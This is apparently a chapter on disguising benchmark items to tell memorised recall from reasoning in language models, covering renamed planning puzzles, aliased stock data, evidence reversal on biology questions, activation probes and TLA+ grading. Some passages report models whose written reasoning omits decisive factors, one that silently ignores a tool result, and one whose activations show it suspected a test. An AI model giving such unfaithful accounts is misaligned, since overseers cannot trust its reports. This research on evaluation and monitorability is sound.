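The researchers also checked whether the models were just undoing the transformation of the values on the solubility benchmark. They replaced the straight-line rule with a wave that rises and falls twice over the range, so that compounds with different solubilities could receive the same number. Remembering a compound's true solubility was then almost useless unless the model also worked out the wave. A method that averages the values of the most similar molecules reached a correlation of 0.49. Three large models still reached 0.63 to 0.75, so they were learning from the examples, at least on this benchmark.

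### Planning puzzles with random names

The researchers in the chemistry study had to infer recall from digits. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) could look for recognition more directly, because Google's Gemini models provide text of their reasoning.

The study tested models on planning, in which a solver receives a formal list of possible actions, a starting state and a goal, and has to find a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. It used 360 newly generated puzzles, 45 in each of eight families called domains. In Blocksworld, for example, the solver restacks blocks one at a time, and in Sokoban it pushes boxes onto marked squares. The disguised version replaced the names of all actions, relations and objects with random strings. Each model had one attempt per puzzle, and a separate program checked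 every plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 puzzles with the real names and 231 with random ones. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that doesn't use the meaning of names, solved 234 either way.

Gemini often named the original domain in its reasoning. It recognised Sokoban, for example, from a grid in which one thing pushes another. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. The prompt may have helped with Transport, since it included a worked example from Logistics, which is also about delivering packages.

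If recognising a domain lets a model use remembered strategies, random names should hurt its performance less in the domains it recognises. The table adds up Corrêa and colleagues' results separately for the domains Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and those it did not, with 180 puzzles in each group. Corrêa and colleagues do not report which domains the other models recognised.

| Model | Recognised group, real names | Recognised group, random names | Other group, real names | Other group, random names |
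|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 | 97 | 141 | 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 | 91 | 128 | 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 | 43 | 132 | 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 12 | 107 | 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer puzzles in each group, a loss of 7% of its original score in the domains it recognised and 5% in the others. Recognition therefore gave no visible advantage. Corrêa and colleagues concluded that the model was doing more than recalling familiar domains, since it kept nearly all of its score in the domains it had not named.

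That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is a weak test of whether recognition helps. The domains differ in many ways besides how recognisable they are. Within the recognised group, the model's score fell from 25 to 18 in Floortile and rose from 30 to 34 in Transport, so an average over four domains could easily hide a modest effect. The model may also have recognised some of the other domains without naming them.

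GPT-5 lost 41% of its score in the four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and 17% in the others, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%. Random names may do the most harm in those four domains. If so, recognition could have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it lost equal shares in both groups. Gemini 3 Pro also lost about the same share in both groups, 13%, but nobody has reported whether it recognised the same four domains.

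A model can also solve a renamed puzzle without recognising it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied Blocksworld under 15 sets of names and found evidence that reasoning models build internal representations of the renamed actions as they work. A model that learns what "act3" does by trying it out doesn't need to know that the action is usually called "stack". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning on the disguised puzzles than on the originals, which would fit this explanation, but decoding the names would also take more reasoning.

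### A disguise that largely held

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests how well AI agents trade shares in the CSI300, an index of 300 large companies on Chinese exchanges, using historical data from January 2024 to April 2026. The data had to be disguised because people write about these companies constantly, and an agent that remembers how a company fared can make money without analysing anything.

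When agents could see the real names, they drew on outside knowledge. One model bought shares in the distiller Kweichow Moutai and described it as "liquor leader", although the data contained only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them. In another test, a model received only stock codes, with no market data. It traded and lost a little money when the codes were real, but kept everything in cash when they were invented.

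The full disguise replaces each company's name with an alias such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. The aliases stay fixed during a run and change between runs. When an agent asks for data on asset_0006, the software looks up the real company, fetches the figures and restores the alias before the agent sees the result. Under this disguise, the agents' explanations referred only to things like recent returns and volatility.

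Zhu and colleagues tested the disguise by asking ten models to break it. They gave each model the same disguised data that a trading agent would see, for 200 combinations of company and date, and asked for five guesses at the company and an estimate of the date. The strongest attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, included the right company in its five guesses 10.2% of the time. No model's first guess was right more than 3.0% of the time.

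Zhu and colleagues describe these results as close to chance and the remaining leakage as negligible. The first claim is too generous. Random guessing would put the right company in the top five only 1.4% of the time, while the best attacker did so 10.2% of the time and the worst 2.8%. With 200 trials, sampling error alone cannot explain the best attacker's result. One attacker also placed the date within seven trading days 16.0% of the time, against 1.9% by chance.

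The strictest measure required an attacker to place the correct company in its top five guesses and give a date within seven trading days of the true one. No attacker did both more than 1.5% of the time. Even so, an agent that knows the company but not the date can still use what it remembers about the business.

Some of the attackers' success may have come from seeing which board of the exchange a share trades on. The disguise left the board visible because agents need it to know the limit on daily price changes, which differs between boards. The 1.4% baseline appears to ignore this information. If a board had 50 of the 300 companies, five random guesses from that board would include the right one 10% of the time.

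Even so, the best attacker failed to identify the company in about nine cases out of ten. The data probably contained enough information to identify it much more often. There are 300 companies and 548 trading days, or about 164,000 combinations, so 17.3 bits would single one out. A few exact returns could supply that, and anyone with a database of past prices could look up the match. The models evidently hadn't memorised daily prices well enough, or couldn't retrieve them from the numbers. The same disguise might fail against an agent with internet access.

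Masking has worked less well on other financial data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models often reproduced past values of economic and financial variables almost exactly, and that masking did not prevent it. This may be the same contrast as the one between boiling points and benchmark tables. Newspapers repeat well-known economic figures many times, but few texts discuss how one company's shares moved over a particular 20 days.

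### How to run an identification probe

The attack on the trading benchmark is an identification probe, a separate test in which a model tries to name the disguised original. Evaluators can run such a probe on almost any disguised test.

The attacker model should receive everything the test-taker would receive, including file names and tool outputs. The prompt should state that the names have been changed and request several guesses at the originals, in order of likelihood. It should require guesses even when the attacker is unsure, since otherwise a model that withholds uncertain guesses looks the same as one that recognises nothing. It should also request partial identifications, such as the type of company or a gene's family, because these can be enough for a model to recall useful facts. Several models should act as attackers, including the strongest available.

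An evaluator can test a disguise by asking the attacker to name the original or to choose it from a list. A list makes answers easy to score and sets a known chance of guessing correctly. It also makes the attacker's task easier, so a failure is stronger evidence that the disguise works. The wrong candidates must match whatever the disguise leaves visible. If the problem describes a gene active in the eye and only one candidate is active there, the attacker can find the answer by elimination.

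With *N* equally likely candidates and *k* different guesses, the chance of including the right one is *k*/*N*, so five guesses among 300 companies give 1.7%. This baseline is too low if a visible field narrows the choice, as the board did in the trading data, or if both the test writer and the attacker favour famous examples. A better baseline is how often the attacker is right when given the same prompt with the evidence removed or replaced with evidence from a different item.

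The probe also needs a positive control, like the boiling points in the molecular study. The evaluator can include some items with a deliberately weak disguise. If the attacker fails on those too, the prompt may be at fault.

When correct guesses are much more common than chance would produce, a correct guess is strong evidence that the disguise has failed for that item, while a wrong guess is much weaker evidence that it has worked. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely to recognise an item as not. If the model recognises it, the probe gets the right name 60% of the time, and if it doesn't, a guess is right 1.4% of the time. A correct guess then raises the probability of recognition from 50% to about 98%, but a wrong guess only lowers it to about 29%.

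More trials help only if they use different items. If an attacker fails on all of 200 independent items, the evaluator can be about 95% confident that the attacker's true success rate is below 1.5%. If it fails 200 times on the same item, the evaluator learns mainly that one prompt doesn't work on that item.

A different prompt can greatly change how much a model recalls. In a parallel run of the boiling-point experiment, Busch and colleagues told the models to average the values of similar molecules instead of asking directly for a number. The models recalled far fewer exact values, although they had the same knowledge in both runs.

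The real task can also give a model more information than the probe did. The attackers on the trading benchmark saw one set of tool results for each company and date, but a trading agent can make up to 99 tool calls at each step, and every company keeps the same alias until the run ends.

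## Telling silent recall from reasoning

An identification probe shows whether a model can name a disguised original when asked, but not what the model does during the test. The model may re-identify the original and use stored facts about it without mentioning either step. This is **silent mapping**, and the model's written working can look like an ordinary analysis of the supplied data.

An evaluator who suspects silent mapping needs to know whether the model recognised the original, whether it used stored facts about it, and whether those facts decided the answer. A model can recognise the original without using stored facts about it, or use them without their deciding the answer.

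Suppose a test supplies 20 years of counts for velds and torrs, the invented prey and predators. One question asks in which year velds were most numerous. A model may recognise the predator-prey cycle, but it doesn't need that knowledge to find the largest number in a column. Another question asks which population peaks first. The model may recall that predators peak after prey, check the table, see that velds do peak first and answer "velds". Although it used a stored fact, that fact decided the answer only if the model would still have said "velds" had the table shown torrs peaking first.

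### Why one run is not enough

On the original table, a model that follows the data and one that relies on memory both answer "velds". Zhang and Li's proof implies that no evaluator who grades only that run can tell them apart, because their steps can be identical until the data change.

The proof shows only that both agents are possible, not how often real models ignore the data. It also does not cover evaluators who can inspect a model's internal computation.

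### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li therefore changed the data to see whether the answers changed. They searched the 193 questions in the scientific-discovery part of BAISBench for ones that a single calculation on the supplied data could decide, and found 22. They dropped four of these because the data did not support the benchmark's own answer, which left 18.

For each question they fixed the calculation, or **reference statistic**, in advance. For the question about endothelial cells in tendon, the statistic is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 has the highest value of the four options. They then made three edited versions of the data:

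- A *harmless edit* shuffles the order of the cells and genes and renames the donors. The statistic still picks PECAM1, so the answer should stay the same.
- *Withdrawn evidence* means, in this case, deleting PECAM1 from the file. The agent should change its answer or state that the data cannot decide the question. For other questions, Zhang and Li removed a comparison group or made the candidate groups equal.
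- *Reversed evidence* makes the data support another option. Here Zhang and Li swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, a marker of muscle stem cells, in every cell. PAX7 now has the endothelial pattern, so the agent should choose it.

They recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had the intended effect. They then gave the same agent each version in a fresh workspace, with the same prompt and no internet access. The agent had to give an answer, state its confidence, and say whether the data supported the answer.

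**Evidence-grounded accuracy** (EGA) combines the results:

EGA = Pr[*a*(*E*) = *c*\* and (*a*(*W*) ≠ *a*(*E*) or flag(*W*)) and *a*(*R*) = *c*′]

Here *E* is the original data, *a*(*E*) is the agent's answer on that data, and *c*\* is the benchmark's correct answer. *W* is the data with the evidence withdrawn, *R* is the data with the evidence reversed, and *c*′ is the answer that the reversed data support. flag(*W*) is true if the agent explicitly states that the withdrawn data do not support an answer. An agent gets credit only if it is right on the original data, responds to the withdrawal of the evidence, and gives *c*′ on the reversed data. The harmless edit separately checks that answers don't change just because the files did.

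Sixteen runs answered the PECAM1 question, and all of them were right on the original data.

| Runs | PECAM1 deleted | Values swapped | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | PECAM1, with a warning | PAX7 | Follows the evidence |
| 2 (GPT-5.6-Terra) | PECAM1, no warning | PAX7 | Elimination |
| 11 (all other runs) | PECAM1, no warning | PECAM1 | Recall |

Ordinary accuracy on this question is therefore 100%, while evidence-grounded accuracy is 3 out of 16, or 19%. The Haiku runs still chose PECAM1 after the deletion, but they earn credit because they said the data were insufficient to choose an answer. The pattern names describe only behaviour. Memory is the most likely explanation for the eleven runs whose answer stayed the same after both edits, but nobody observed recall directly.

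### How the agents responded

The harmless edits made no measurable difference. The Claude agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, exactly as often as when they ran twice on the original data.

After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents stated in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the original answer anyway. The benchmark still awarded 77% of full credit. When Zhang and Li reversed the evidence, the agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Overall, the agents scored 41% on evidence-grounded accuracy, compared with 95% on ordinary accuracy.

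| Agent | Correct with data (%) | Correct without data (%) | Followed reversed evidence (%) | EGA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | 85 | 59 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 89 | 52 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 74 | 72 | 56 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100 | 81 | 65 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94 | 80 | 63 | 35 |
| Biomni (running Sonnet 5) | 100 | Not tested | 67 | 39 |

Haiku had the lowest ordinary accuracy but the highest evidence-grounded accuracy, while Sonnet 5 under Claude Code had the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest evidence-grounded accuracy. Sonnet also answered the most questions without data, which fits the idea that a model with more stored answers relies on them more. With only six agents, though, the ordering could be due to chance. Haiku's lead also came partly from cases where it changed its answer after a deletion but didn't say that anything was missing.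 On a stricter measure that requires an explicit warning, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

The 41% figure probably understates how much the agents used the data. Deleting a gene removes the evidence for it but leaves the evidence against the other three options, so an agent can rule those out and choose the missing gene. That is reasoning from data, but the measure counts it as a failure unless the agent adds a warning.

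The multiple-choice format also pushed agents to commit to an answer. When Zhang and Li added an option saying that the data were insufficient, the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never on the original data. The option reduced credit for the old answer from 77% to 31% in runs with withdrawn evidence, but only from 30% to 21% in runs with reversed evidence. The format therefore doesn't explain most of the failures to follow reversed evidence.

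### Hiding the gene names

The agents could see the real names in the main experiment, so they didn't have to infer them. To test whether stored knowledge was overriding the data, Zhang and Li replaced the names with opaque identifiers and repeated the whole procedure on the ten gene questions. The table gives the results for the three Claude models.

| Measure | Real names (%) | Hidden names (%) |
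|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87 | 27 |
| Correct with original data | 94 | 91 |
| Credit for the original answer after withdrawal | 79 | 52 |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58 | 93 |
| Credit for the original answer after reversal | 36 | 4 |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39 | 69 |

The agents could analyse the data, since they did so almost as well without the gene names. Yet when they could see the names, they ignored the reversed evidence in many of the runs, most likely because they were answering from stored facts about the genes. The two GPT models changed in the same way. Each followed 53% of the reversals when the names were visible, and they followed 93% and 87% when the names were hidden.

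The models still recognised the source study for the eye-disease question from the background text. With that question excluded, the Claude models' no-data baseline fell from 85% to 22%, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 54% to 93%.

The experiment also gives some evidence about silent mapping. An agent that translated an identifier back into "PECAM1" and trusted its memory would have kept the original answer after the reversal. Credit for the original answer fell to 4%, so this must have been rare. But an agent that recognised the gene and deferred to the data would have followed the reversal, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agents recognised the gene.

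Reversal can also miss silent mapping if the model re-identifies genes from their activity in the data instead of from the text. After Zhang and Li swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, the identifier for PAX7 has PECAM1's pattern. The model might mistake that identifier for PECAM1, recall that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells and choose it. The test would count this as following the evidence. To catch it, an evaluator would need an edit that changes the answer but preserves whatever the model uses to identify the gene.

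One comparison in the main experiment fits this explanation less well. If stored answers interfere with agents' use of the data, agents should follow reversals less often on questions they can answer from memory. But they followed 62% of reversals on questions they answered correctly without the data, and 57% on questions they answered incorrectly. Hiding the names is the more direct test, as Zhang and Li say, because it compares the same questions with and without the names. However, that test covers only ten questions, and they acknowledge that hiding the names also removes other cues.

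### When distrusting the data is good science

A scientist who sees data that contradict well-established biology may reasonably suspect the data. In one question, Zhang and Li altered the data to move the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive pigment in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 noticed that RHO was far more active in cones, rightly suspected the column, which it said "looks mis-annotated", and answered "rods" from known biology.

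Prior probabilities can justify this response. Suppose a biologist puts the chance that textbooks are wrong about RHO at one in a million and the chance that a file has mislabelled columns at one in a thousand. If both would explain the strange result equally well, mislabelling is a thousand times more likely.

Zhang and Li reply that in most runs where the agent kept the original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. They add that agents followed reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, 67% of the time, only slightly more often than other reversals. They also object that agents doubted only the evidence that contradicted the expected answer.

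The first two points are the strongest. An agent with a good reason to reject the data should give it, and no textbook rules out an ordinary shift in cell proportions. Selective doubt is weaker evidence against the agents, because people rightly scrutinise surprising results more than expected ones. The results by type of question also support the reply. If justified distrust explained most of the failures, agents should have resisted most where the edit contradicted the best-known facts. Yet they followed 81% of reversals about which cells a gene is active in, a group that includes the RHO question, and only 17% of those about how a gene's activity differs between conditions. The contrast is only suggestive, because the first group contains three questions and the second contains two.

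Hiding the names doesn't settle the dispute, because an agent that can't identify the gene can't use known biology to challenge the data. But although the objection may justify the agents' judgement, it doesn't validate the benchmark's score. If an agent would answer "rods" whatever the file contained, its correct answer on the original file isn't evidence that it can analyse such files, however sensible its reasons. A test writer could reduce the ambiguity by asking what the supplied data show instead of what is true.

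### What written reasoning can show

A simpler approach is to search the model's reasoning for the point where it identifies the original. This sometimes works, as when Gemini identified a puzzle disguised with random strings as Sokoban. An evaluator learns much less from finding no such point.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of stored knowledge silently overriding a prompt in *Would this change your answer?*. They built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, edits the prompt and checks whether the behaviour changes. One user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model Qwen3-8B portrayed the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning didn't discuss how to portray him. In the other three, it stated his neutrality as a fact and didn't mention that the user had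 said the opposite. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, only 3 of 30 responses described him as seeking peace.

The model is small, and it did not have to map a disguised name to a real one because the prompt named Wilson. But its reasoning gave no sign that stored facts determined the portrayal, which became clear only when the name was changed.

Models also give wrong reasons for their choices. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' examples, the model had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* and explained that the programme had been a hit. When the researchers moved the cartoon from the start of the list to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found that explanations from larger models, including GPT-5.5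 and Claude Opus 4.8, left out factors that had changed the models' decisions and stressed others that had made little difference.

Written reasoning is more informative in some conditions than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models often followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, but tended to reason faithfully when they needed the written steps to reach the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, limited to one type of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than other models. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability. Reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

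If this pattern holds for disguises, a model that has to decode a disguise piece by piece will probably write down its steps, while one that recognises a famous equation doesn't need to. The easiest disguises to see through would then be the ones a model is most likely to decode without writing down how.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* tested the model QwQ-32B on the Blocksworld puzzle with 15 sets of replacement names. When the names were random strings, which was the case in one set, the model openly recognised the puzzle and translated the terms back. It needed only about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 on the other versions. The researchers saw no recognition in the model's reasoning on the other 14, and inferred that it was solving those puzzles without retrieving the original. The lack of any mention only weakly supports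 that inference. The length of the reasoning supports it better, because a model that had silently recognised the puzzle would have had less to work out.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

The timing of an answer can also be a clue. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS partway through their reasoning. The first was a **probe**, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The second was to interrupt the model and make it answer at once. The third was to have a separate model read the reasoning so far and say whether it had reached an answer.

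On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the reader could tell what the answer would be. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the two figures were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227.

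If a model settles on an answer to a disguised problem before it examines the evidence, the evaluator has reason to suspect recall. Requiring the model to answer before it opens the data measures the no-data baseline within a single run.

However, an early answer doesn't prove recall, because a model can also do some reasoning internally without writing it down. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), models solved some mathematics questions without writing any reasoning. To check for memorisation, the researchers made small edits that changed a question's meaning. A model that had memorised the solution should tend to repeat the old answer, while one that was reasoning should adapt to the edit. Reversing the evidence uses the same logic.

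Long reasoning can also hide memorisation. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) compared a model's accuracy on questions from its training data with its accuracy on fresh ones. The gap widened as the researchers cut more of the written reasoning, because the model could still produce memorised answers without it. With the full reasoning, the model also solved many of the fresh questions, so the memorised ones stood out less.

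### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations may contain a trace of recognition even when the model doesn't write down that it has recognised something. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions had to carry information about the original activation.

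They used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that it suspected it was being tested, even where its written reasoning didn't mention this. On some benchmarks, the test's name appeared in the descriptions. Nobody can check a model's belief directly, so the researchers looked at whether the signs varied as they would if the suspicion were real. The signs were more common in tests than in ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the test scenarios more realistic.

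This is close to what an evaluator would want to know about a disguise, but the descriptions often contain false details and are more reliable about broad themes than about specifics. An evaluator might be able to trust a description that mentions blood vessels but not one that names PECAM1, and the evaluator needs the exact gene.

The same paper describes a case in which an answer the model had already computed overrode the evidence. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91",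 computed before the tool call, outweighed one for "ends in 92" from the tool's result. The model had calculated 491 instead of remembering it from training, but a remembered fact could compete with supplied evidence in the same way.

Researchers have also tried to list the stored facts that a model draws on. In *Unveiling LLMs*, Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 judge short claims such as "Charlemagne was crowned emperor on Christmas Day". They combined the model's activations for each claim, inserted the result into a separate prompt and had the model write out the facts that the activations contained, such as the date of Christmas. This tests whether the activations contain a fact, but not whether that fact determines the model's answer.

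Reading activations has been a poor guide to what causes a model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent a model's response and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the response. The agent could use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including the one developed by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the feature did affect the behaviour, they mentioned the effect only 0.6% of the time.

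### A probe for renamed things

A more targeted method would be to train a probe to detect a particular real thing in items that name it, then apply the probe to items that hide the name. The first step is feasible. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that simple linear probes could identify which named person, place or other entity a text referred to, scoring about 0.9 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications.

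For the tendon question, an evaluator would collect many texts that mention PECAM1 or other genes, record the model's activations, and train the probe to identify which gene each text is about. The evaluator would then give the model the renamed question and apply the probe to the activations where "G21386" appears. If the probe identified PECAM1 much more often than chance, that would be evidence that the model recognized the gene.

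A probe trained this way may only learn to detect the letters "PECAM1". It will then find nothing in a renamed item, even if the model has recognised the gene. The evaluator should therefore include training texts that describe the gene without naming it, and test the probe on descriptions left out of its training.

Interpreting a probe's result requires several controls. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) retrained its probes 200 times with shuffled labels to see how well they would score with nothing to find. It also tested its whole procedure on a model trained to report the signal, so that a negative result would be informative. A similar check for a disguised gene would be to state in the prompt that G21386 is PECAM1 and confirm that the probe then detects PECAM1.

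The probe may have detected a role instead of an identity, and this possibility is the hardest to rule out. In *Fluid Representations*, QwQ-32B's activations for renamed Blocksworld actions became more like its activations for the original actions as it worked. Its activations for "attack", the new name for picking up a block, may have come to resemble those for "pick up" only because both words did the same job in the puzzle. Likewise, a model's activations for a renamed gene that is active in endothelial cells might resemble those for PECAM1 even if the model hasn't identified the gene. To test for this, an evaluator could apply the probe to an invented gene with the same activity pattern. If the probe detected PECAM1 as often as it did for the renamed gene, it would probably be detecting the role, although the model might also have mistaken the invented gene for PECAM1.

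Even when a probe correctly detects information in a model's activations, the model may not be using it. In *Slot Machines* (2026), a model read a list of characters with different traits. A probe could detect one character's trait in the activations for the next character, but changing those activations had almost no effect on whether the model reported the trait.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) found a similar gap in a small model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model followed the name 67% of the time. A probe could detect the names from the earliest layer, but erasing the direction it found changed nothing. However, this edit was weaker than the random edit used for comparison. Blocking the model's access to the names in four middle layers reduced name-following to 16% and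 left accuracy at 90% when the names matched their descriptions.

The evaluator therefore has to intervene. A standard method is activation patching, in which the evaluator copies an internal state from one run into another and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. The most useful starting point would be a renamed question where the model kept its old answer even though the evidence had been reversed. The evaluator would replace the part of the activations that identifies PECAM1 with the corresponding part for another gene, leaving the data unchanged. If the model then followed the reversed evidence, it had probably been answering from its knowledge of PECAM1.

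This experiment needs controls too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching unrelated states, and warns that a patch can move correlated information along with its target or put the model in a state it would never reach on its own. In *Fluid Representations*, injecting activations from late in successful solutions improved QwQ-32B's accuracy on the renamed puzzles, but injecting random noise into the early layers also improved it, perhaps by disrupting the misleading everyday meanings of the new names. Even if a patch has no effect, the model may still be using the information through another route.

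No published study appears to have done this for disguised science. *Fluid Representations* comes closest, but it used a planning puzzle and tested whether the model builds useful representations of renamed actions, not whether it silently retrieves the originals. The experiment would also require access to the model's activations, which outside evaluators generally have only for models with downloadable weights. Without that access, evaluators can still reverse the evidence for any model that accepts a data file.

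## What a lower score after renaming does and does not show

Reversing the evidence takes careful editing, and many researchers use a simpler test. They rename everything in a problem, run the model again and compare the two scores. If the score falls, they often conclude that the model had been relying on memory. The argument has three steps:

1. Renaming leaves the problem as hard as it was.
2. The model scores lower on the renamed version.
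3. The lost part of the score must therefore have come from recall.

The weak point is the assumption of equal difficulty, which Wu, Qiu and colleagues had already questioned in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. A score can fall for several reasons at once. Roughly,

drop = *R* + *C* + *E* + *G* − *H*

Here *R* is the drop in score from lost recall, *C* is the drop from working with unfamiliar names, *E* is the drop from losing evidence that the old names supplied, and *G* is the drop from correct answers that the grader rejects because of their names. *H* is any gain from removing names that had misled the model. The usual argument depends on every term except *R* being zero. A single comparison gives only one number, so it cannot determine all five terms.

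### A grader that looked for names

*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests the assumption using TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system such as a database may behave. A TLA+ specification lists the system's variables, their possible starting values and the steps that can change them. A program called a model checker explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. The researchers could also use the checker to confirm that a renamed specification still behaved like the original.

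One study took 111 specifications from a benchmark built on public code repositories and replaced the human-chosen names with random strings. Each language model read an English description of a system and had to write the specification. Claude Opus 4.8 got 28.3% right with the original names and 18.2% with the random ones. The usual interpretation is that about a third of its original score came from memory.

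Most of that loss came from the grading. One task describes a barrier, a point where computer processes wait until all of them have arrived. The benchmark's grading file checks two properties by name, "TypeOK" and "BarrierProperty", but neither name appears in the description. A model might guess "TypeOK", because many TLA+ authors use it. After renaming, the properties are called "Octvcq" and "Bvwcdylhaazalut", which nobody could guess. Opus 4.8 wrote five specifications for the renamed barrier, and the grader failed all five even though they behaved correctly.

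In 78 of the 111 tasks, the description left out at least one name that the grader required. Opus 4.8's score on those tasks fell from 11.3% to zero after renaming. On the other 33, it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the 11.3% may have come from recall, since a model that remembered the published file would know the missing names. But the grader would have failed the renamed answers whether or not the original ones relied on recall, so the fall to zero can't show how much of the 11.3% did.

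The researchers then built a second grader that ignores names and compares what two specifications allow a system to do. It could handle 90 of the tasks. It accepted all 90 renamed reference specifications and rejected all 105 they had deliberately broken. Under this grader, Opus 4.8's drop on the 90 tasks shrank from 10.4 points to 3.1, and GPT-5's shrank from 2.4 points to zero. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's 3.1-point drop is −0.9 to 7.3, so a moderate loss is still possible. The new grader also rejected some answers that the old one had passed, partly because it can't recognise every correct way of writing a specification. Even if all of those answers were right, Opus 4.8's drop would be 5.1 points, about half the original 10.4.

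Another check counts against memory as the main cause of the drop. The researchers showed Opus 4.8 the first part of each published file and asked it to continue. For 46 files, it reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row. If memory were the main cause, scores on those tasks should have fallen the most, but they fell 8.7 points, compared with 11.1 on the others. The continuation test is a crude measure, though. Opus 4.8 also reproduced at least 50 tokens in a row from 25 of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text.

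### Comparing seen and unseen tasks

Outsiders don't know which specifications Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 saw in training, so Bisharat and colleagues gave extra training to two copies of the open model Gemma 4 31B. They split the test tasks at random into two halves and trained one copy on each half, so that every task was familiar to one copy and new to the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under the grader that ignores names.

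| | Original names | Random names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that trained on the task | 22.0 | 17.1 | 4.9 |
| Copy that did not | 14.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Difference | 8.0 | 4.4 | 3.6 |

Renaming cost 1.3 points even without the extra training. Subtracting this from the drop on the trained tasks gives

(22.0 − 17.1) − (14.0 − 12.7) = 4.9 − 1.3 = 3.6

This calculation, a **difference in differences**, estimates how much of the benefit of training disappeared when the names changed. An evaluator who had only the top row would have attributed all 4.9 points to memory.

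The bottom row shows that training on a task raised the score by 8.0 points with the original names and by 4.4 points with random ones, so more than half of the benefit survived renaming. The 4.9-point drop in score was therefore larger than the effect of the memory that renaming removed (3.6 points) and smaller than the effect of all the memory the model had (8.0 points).

Renaming lowered scores more for a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. Its score fell by 4.9 points (interval 2.0 to 8.4) on tasks left out of its extra training and by 8.2 points, or 3.3 more, on tasks included in it. About 60% of the drop on those included tasks would therefore have happened without the extra training.

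Bisharat and colleagues write that memory plays no part in the 4.9-point loss. That claim is too strong, because the specifications were public and may have been in Qwen's original training data. The difference in differences avoids this problem, since both copies started from the same model. The size of the loss also depends on the set-up. Another pair of Qwen models, which trained on the test specifications as files without descriptions, lost only 0.4 points on the files they hadn't trained on. In the main experiment, the loss rose to 9.8 points when the researchers kept only the 43 tasks on which no answer reached the length limit.

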